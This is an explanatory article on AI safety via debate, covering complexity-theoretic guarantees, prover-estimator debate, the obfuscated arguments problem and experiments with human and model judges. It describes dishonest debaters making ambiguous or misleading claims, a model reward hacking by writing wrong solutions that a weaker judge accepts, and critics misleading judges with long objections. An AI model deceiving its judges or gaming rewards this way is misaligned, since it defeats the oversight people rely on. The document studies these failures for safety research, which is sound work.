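| Debate with cross-examination | NEXP | Problems whose solutions have proofs that may be exponentially long but consist of checkable steps | The judge can question copies of a debater that cannot communicate |

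All three results also assume that the judge is a polynomial-time algorithm that makes no mistakes, and that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly.

A referee who questions the debaters privately cannot decide problems outside EXP, because fast algorithms for two-player games can find the winner in exponential time, as *Interactive proofs with competing teams of no-signaling provers* (2010) explains. This limit applies to debaters that remember everything they have said. If they forget what they have said, the referee can decide a class that contains both EXP and NEXP, according to *Non-Cooperative Rational Interactive Proofs* (2017).

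In the version of cross-examination that Barnes and Christiano describe in *Debate update*, the organisers save a copy of a debater whenever it makes a statement. The opponent can later question this copy, which deliberately has no memory of the later debate and so does not know which part of the argument is in dispute. A dishonest debater must therefore settle all the details of its story in advance or risk contradicting itself. This commits the debater to an argument too long to write down, much as a Merkle root commits a party to the contents of a memory too large to send.

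These results are weaker than they sound because they assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power. To win a dispute about the number of primes below 2^200, the honest debater has to know the correct counts, and the best method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2^100 steps. A dishonest debater can make up its counts without computing them. Under the theorem, the honest debater wins if it can do the computation, but no real system can. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only answers to problems in MA, which have short proofs that a randomized polynomial-time verifier could check directly. Irving and colleagues call the complexity results analogies.

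The results on the judge's own effort are more encouraging. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count how many bits of a debate the judge has to read. Suppose the debate is about the output of a circuit with a million logic gates. One debater writes down the value of every gate, and the other points to one gate whose value does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads 20 bits for the gate's number and three more for its output and two inputs. This is a one-step check with a single round of narrowing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for essentially every problem that debate can decide efficiently, it is enough for the judge to read a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length.

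### Limiting the honest debater's work

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) adopt the requirement from delegation research that an honest party should need only a feasible amount of computation. In their model, the debaters carry out a computation of T steps, some of which require human judgement. They bisect it as above until one step is left for the judge.

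For a computation of T steps, the honest debater's work is proportional to T log T, so a million steps take about 20 million units of work, up to a constant factor. The number of human judgements is constant, however long the computation is. The honest side wins even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. The main theorems about proofs from a single server fail when the computation consults a black box, such as a person's judgement, but competition between two debaters still works.

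People may disagree about a judgement, so a second protocol uses probabilities. Suppose A is reviewing studies on caffeine and learning. It excludes one study because it estimates a 75% chance that a human rater would find a clear flaw there. If B disputes the estimate, raters examine the study, and A wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to 75%.

Small errors in such estimates could add up over a long computation. The theorem therefore requires the computation to be K-Lipschitz, meaning that if the probability of every judgement changes by at most δ, the probability of the final answer changes by less than about Kδ. The number of human judgements then grows with K² but not with T. It may still be very large, since K = 1 requires about 20 million judgements of the disputed step with the constants in the published protocol. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used different constants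 when they formalised the proof in Lean, and much smaller ones may be possible.

After training, users treat the system much like an optimistic rollup, accepting A's answer unless B points out a flaw. The guarantee covers only arguments that a person could check in full, given enough time. It also assumes that the debaters can predict human judgements accurately. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* warns that an argument short enough for an AI system to check may be far too long to write out in a form that people can check.

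### Where an argument differs from a computation

Bisection works in refereed delegation because the program determines one correct state after every step. The steps of an argument are not fixed in this way, so two honest debaters may defend the same answer with different reasons and share no intermediate claims. A judge therefore cannot find an error by comparing their arguments.

Debaters can still narrow a dispute if they agree on what each claim means. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes an argument over a large software change. The critic says one function returns a wrong value, and the change's author traces the function's steps to show it doesn't. The critic then disputes a call to a library, the author cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the documentation is for a different version. The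 judge only has to check which version is in use.

Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people as debaters and judges, and had to add rules because dishonest debaters exploited the lack of fixed steps. Some made an ambiguous statement and later chose whichever meaning suited them, which cross-examination is meant to prevent. Others made claims that were each true but misleading together, so debaters can now dispute whether the claims support the answer. A dishonest debater could also return to the same question endlessly, so a debater now gives up part of its score to choose where the debate goes next, much as each move in Optimism's disputes requires a bond.

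The final check is also less reliable. A human judge, unlike a contract, can choose the wrong side because of how it argues. In an experiment reported in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), rhetorical tricks moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether it was right or wrong.

The two debaters are often copies of one model. If that model wrongly rates a drug as safe, neither copy will point out the danger. A jury of models may not correct this common-cause error, because the strongest judges in *SLMJury* (2026) share most of their mistakes.

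### Errors that neither debater can find

In the prime-counting debate, A could find B's error because A knew the correct counts. In other debates, a debater may know that an answer is wrong without knowing where the argument for it fails. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a number of more than 600 digits that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but nobody knows how to find its factors in a reasonable time. Suppose B claims that it has no prime factors, because there are none below some number X and none above it. At least one of the two claims about X is false, but A would have to make progress on factoring RSA-2048 to tell which.

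If B divides the possible factors into 1,000 ranges and only one of them contains a factor, A has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the right one at random, and B can then divide that range again. A could present its own proof that the quick test is reliable, but B can reply that this proof also has an error somewhere. The judge then has two long arguments, each with an opponent who says it contains an error but cannot point to it. Almost any step the judge checks in either argument will be correct.

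In a debate, the dishonest side can design an argument for which the honest side has no correct version to compare it with. Refereed delegation avoids this problem because the client chooses the program. The honest server has run the same program as its opponent, so it knows the correct state at every midpoint.

Barnes and Christiano doubt that the factoring example would fool a judge in practice, because the honest argument is visibly easier to check. They found harder cases in human debates about physics. The dishonest debater repeatedly chose plausible subclaims that each had about a 50% chance of being true even if the debater's answer was wrong. After enough of these, the debater had several false claims to build on but didn't know which they were.

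Honest arguments were also long. Two of them had about 30 claims each before the debaters had worked out half of the argument, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a final claim to favour the honest side. If an argument needs 100 claims and each has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the whole argument has only a 37% chance of being right.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues responded in 2025 with a protocol in which the honest opponent does not have to locate the error. One debater, the prover, divides its claim into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, assigns a probability to each. The prover must then pick a subclaim and say whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. The debate continues with this subclaim, and a human judges the last one.

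Suppose the prover's conclusion needs ten subclaims to be true, but one is false and neither side knows which. The estimator says that exactly one is false and gives each a 90% chance of being true. The conclusion then fails, although the prover cannot show that any single probability is wrong. If the prover picks a subclaim at random and says that 90% is too low, it has a 90% chance of gaining 0.1 and a 10% chance of losing 0.9, so on average it gains nothing.

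Their theorem concerns arguments with d levels and q subclaims at each division. It has two parts:

- *An honest prover can win.* If the prover can answer every subquestion and its argument is ρ-stable, its expected payoff is at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on nearly all questions, whatever the estimator does.
- *A dishonest prover gains little.* For every prover strategy, there is an estimator that limits the prover's average payoff to P/ρ^(d+1) + η. Here P is the probability that the prover's answer is right, and η is a margin that the estimator can reduce by doing more work.

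An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε. For example, suppose the conclusion is that most studies support a drug, and two thirds of them do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the conclusion, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion needs all ten of its subclaims, ρ is 10.

The estimator's work does not depend on how hard the subclaims are to solve, but it can still be large. It grows with 2^(3q), a factor of about a billion for ten subclaims, so each division must produce only a few subclaims. With ρ = 4 and d = 5, the honest prover's guaranteed payoff is 1/4,096. The margin η must be smaller than this, and the work also grows with 1/η², which multiplies it by more than 16 million.

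A prover with a correct but unstable argument can lose. In rollup terms, the protocol gives up liveness for such answers to preserve safety. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol cannot distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. Three of the co-authors found and corrected an error in the definition of stability in an earlier version of their main theorem. The result reduces the obfuscated arguments problem for questions with robust evidence, but the protocol still cannot handle a long proof that fails if any one line is wrong.

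### Experiments with human and model judges

The 2018 proposal included one small experiment in which two programs argued about which digit an image showed. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels, and debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) summarizes the results of text experiments between 2022 and 2024 as mixed. Debate helped when the debaters could quote a text that the judge could not see, but otherwise it was not consistently better than having the judge answer directly.

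More recent studies record people's opinions before and after a debate, and compare debate with a single AI adviser that argues for a right or wrong answer. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half of them sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19, to judge claims about the disease. The debaters were two copies of GPT-4o with access to reference sources. Carro and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments in three short turns per side. They ran five experiments with 507 people in total, and tested weaker models as judges.

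| Study | Judge | Accuracy before and after debate | Before and after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | People | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | People | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 84.8% → 90.4% | – |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | – |

Both studies are good evidence that hearing two sides helps people more than hearing one. But the judges in the newer study chose between two statements, so 57.6% is not much better than guessing. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, but the rise in accuracy there, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was far from statistically significant. The decline for Claude Sonnet 4 was not significant either.

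*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for the mixed results with model judges. In its experiments, a strong model solved programming and logic problems, a critic commented on the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The judge's score balanced two kinds of error, accepting wrong solutions and rejecting correct ones. Debate raised that score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings and made no clear difference in the other two.

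Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's objections itself. In the other two pairings, the judge tended to treat the objections as testimony instead of checking them. Further rounds of argument had no measurable benefit beyond the critic's first comment. Because they tested only five pairings, Elasky and colleagues regard their explanation as a hypothesis.

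These experiments used models that had not been trained to debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as judge. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers.

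The advantage of two percentage points is small, but the model also stayed near its peak. This matters because developers cannot tell when to stop training if there are no known answers. The result depended on limiting critiques to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right.

### Rewards instead of bonds

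A debater that loses gets a lower reward instead of forfeiting a bond, and training makes the behaviour that led to the loss less likely. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the judge votes eight times. If six votes accept the solution, the solver receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25.

This rule also rewards successful attacks on correct answers. A validator that agrees with a claim can stay silent, but a critic earns almost nothing when the judge accepts a correct solution, so it can increase its reward only by misleading the judge. Such an attack fails in a rollup because the contract executes the disputed step, but it succeeds in debate whenever the judge makes a mistake.

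A rollup needs one honest watcher, and anyone can become one, whereas a debate has only two participants, and in this experiment one model plays both. The model's honesty has to come from training, so the guarantees describe an equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing its strategy. Irving and colleagues hoped that both debaters would be honest in every equilibrium and that training would find one. They also warned that training might be unstable because agents could learn to be honest, forget how to answer lies, and then lose to a debater that starts lying again. The verifier's dilemma has a similar cycle.

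For prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a more precise result. Suppose the prover commits to a strategy first and the estimator then responds almost as well as possible. If suitable stable arguments exist for nearly all questions, a prover that comes close to its best payoff is right with probability above 1 − 5ε, where ε is a small tolerance. In principle, developers could use the prover's average payoff to tell whether training had worked. But a prover can also earn a high payoff against a badly trained estimator, so developers would first have to show that the estimator was close to its best response.
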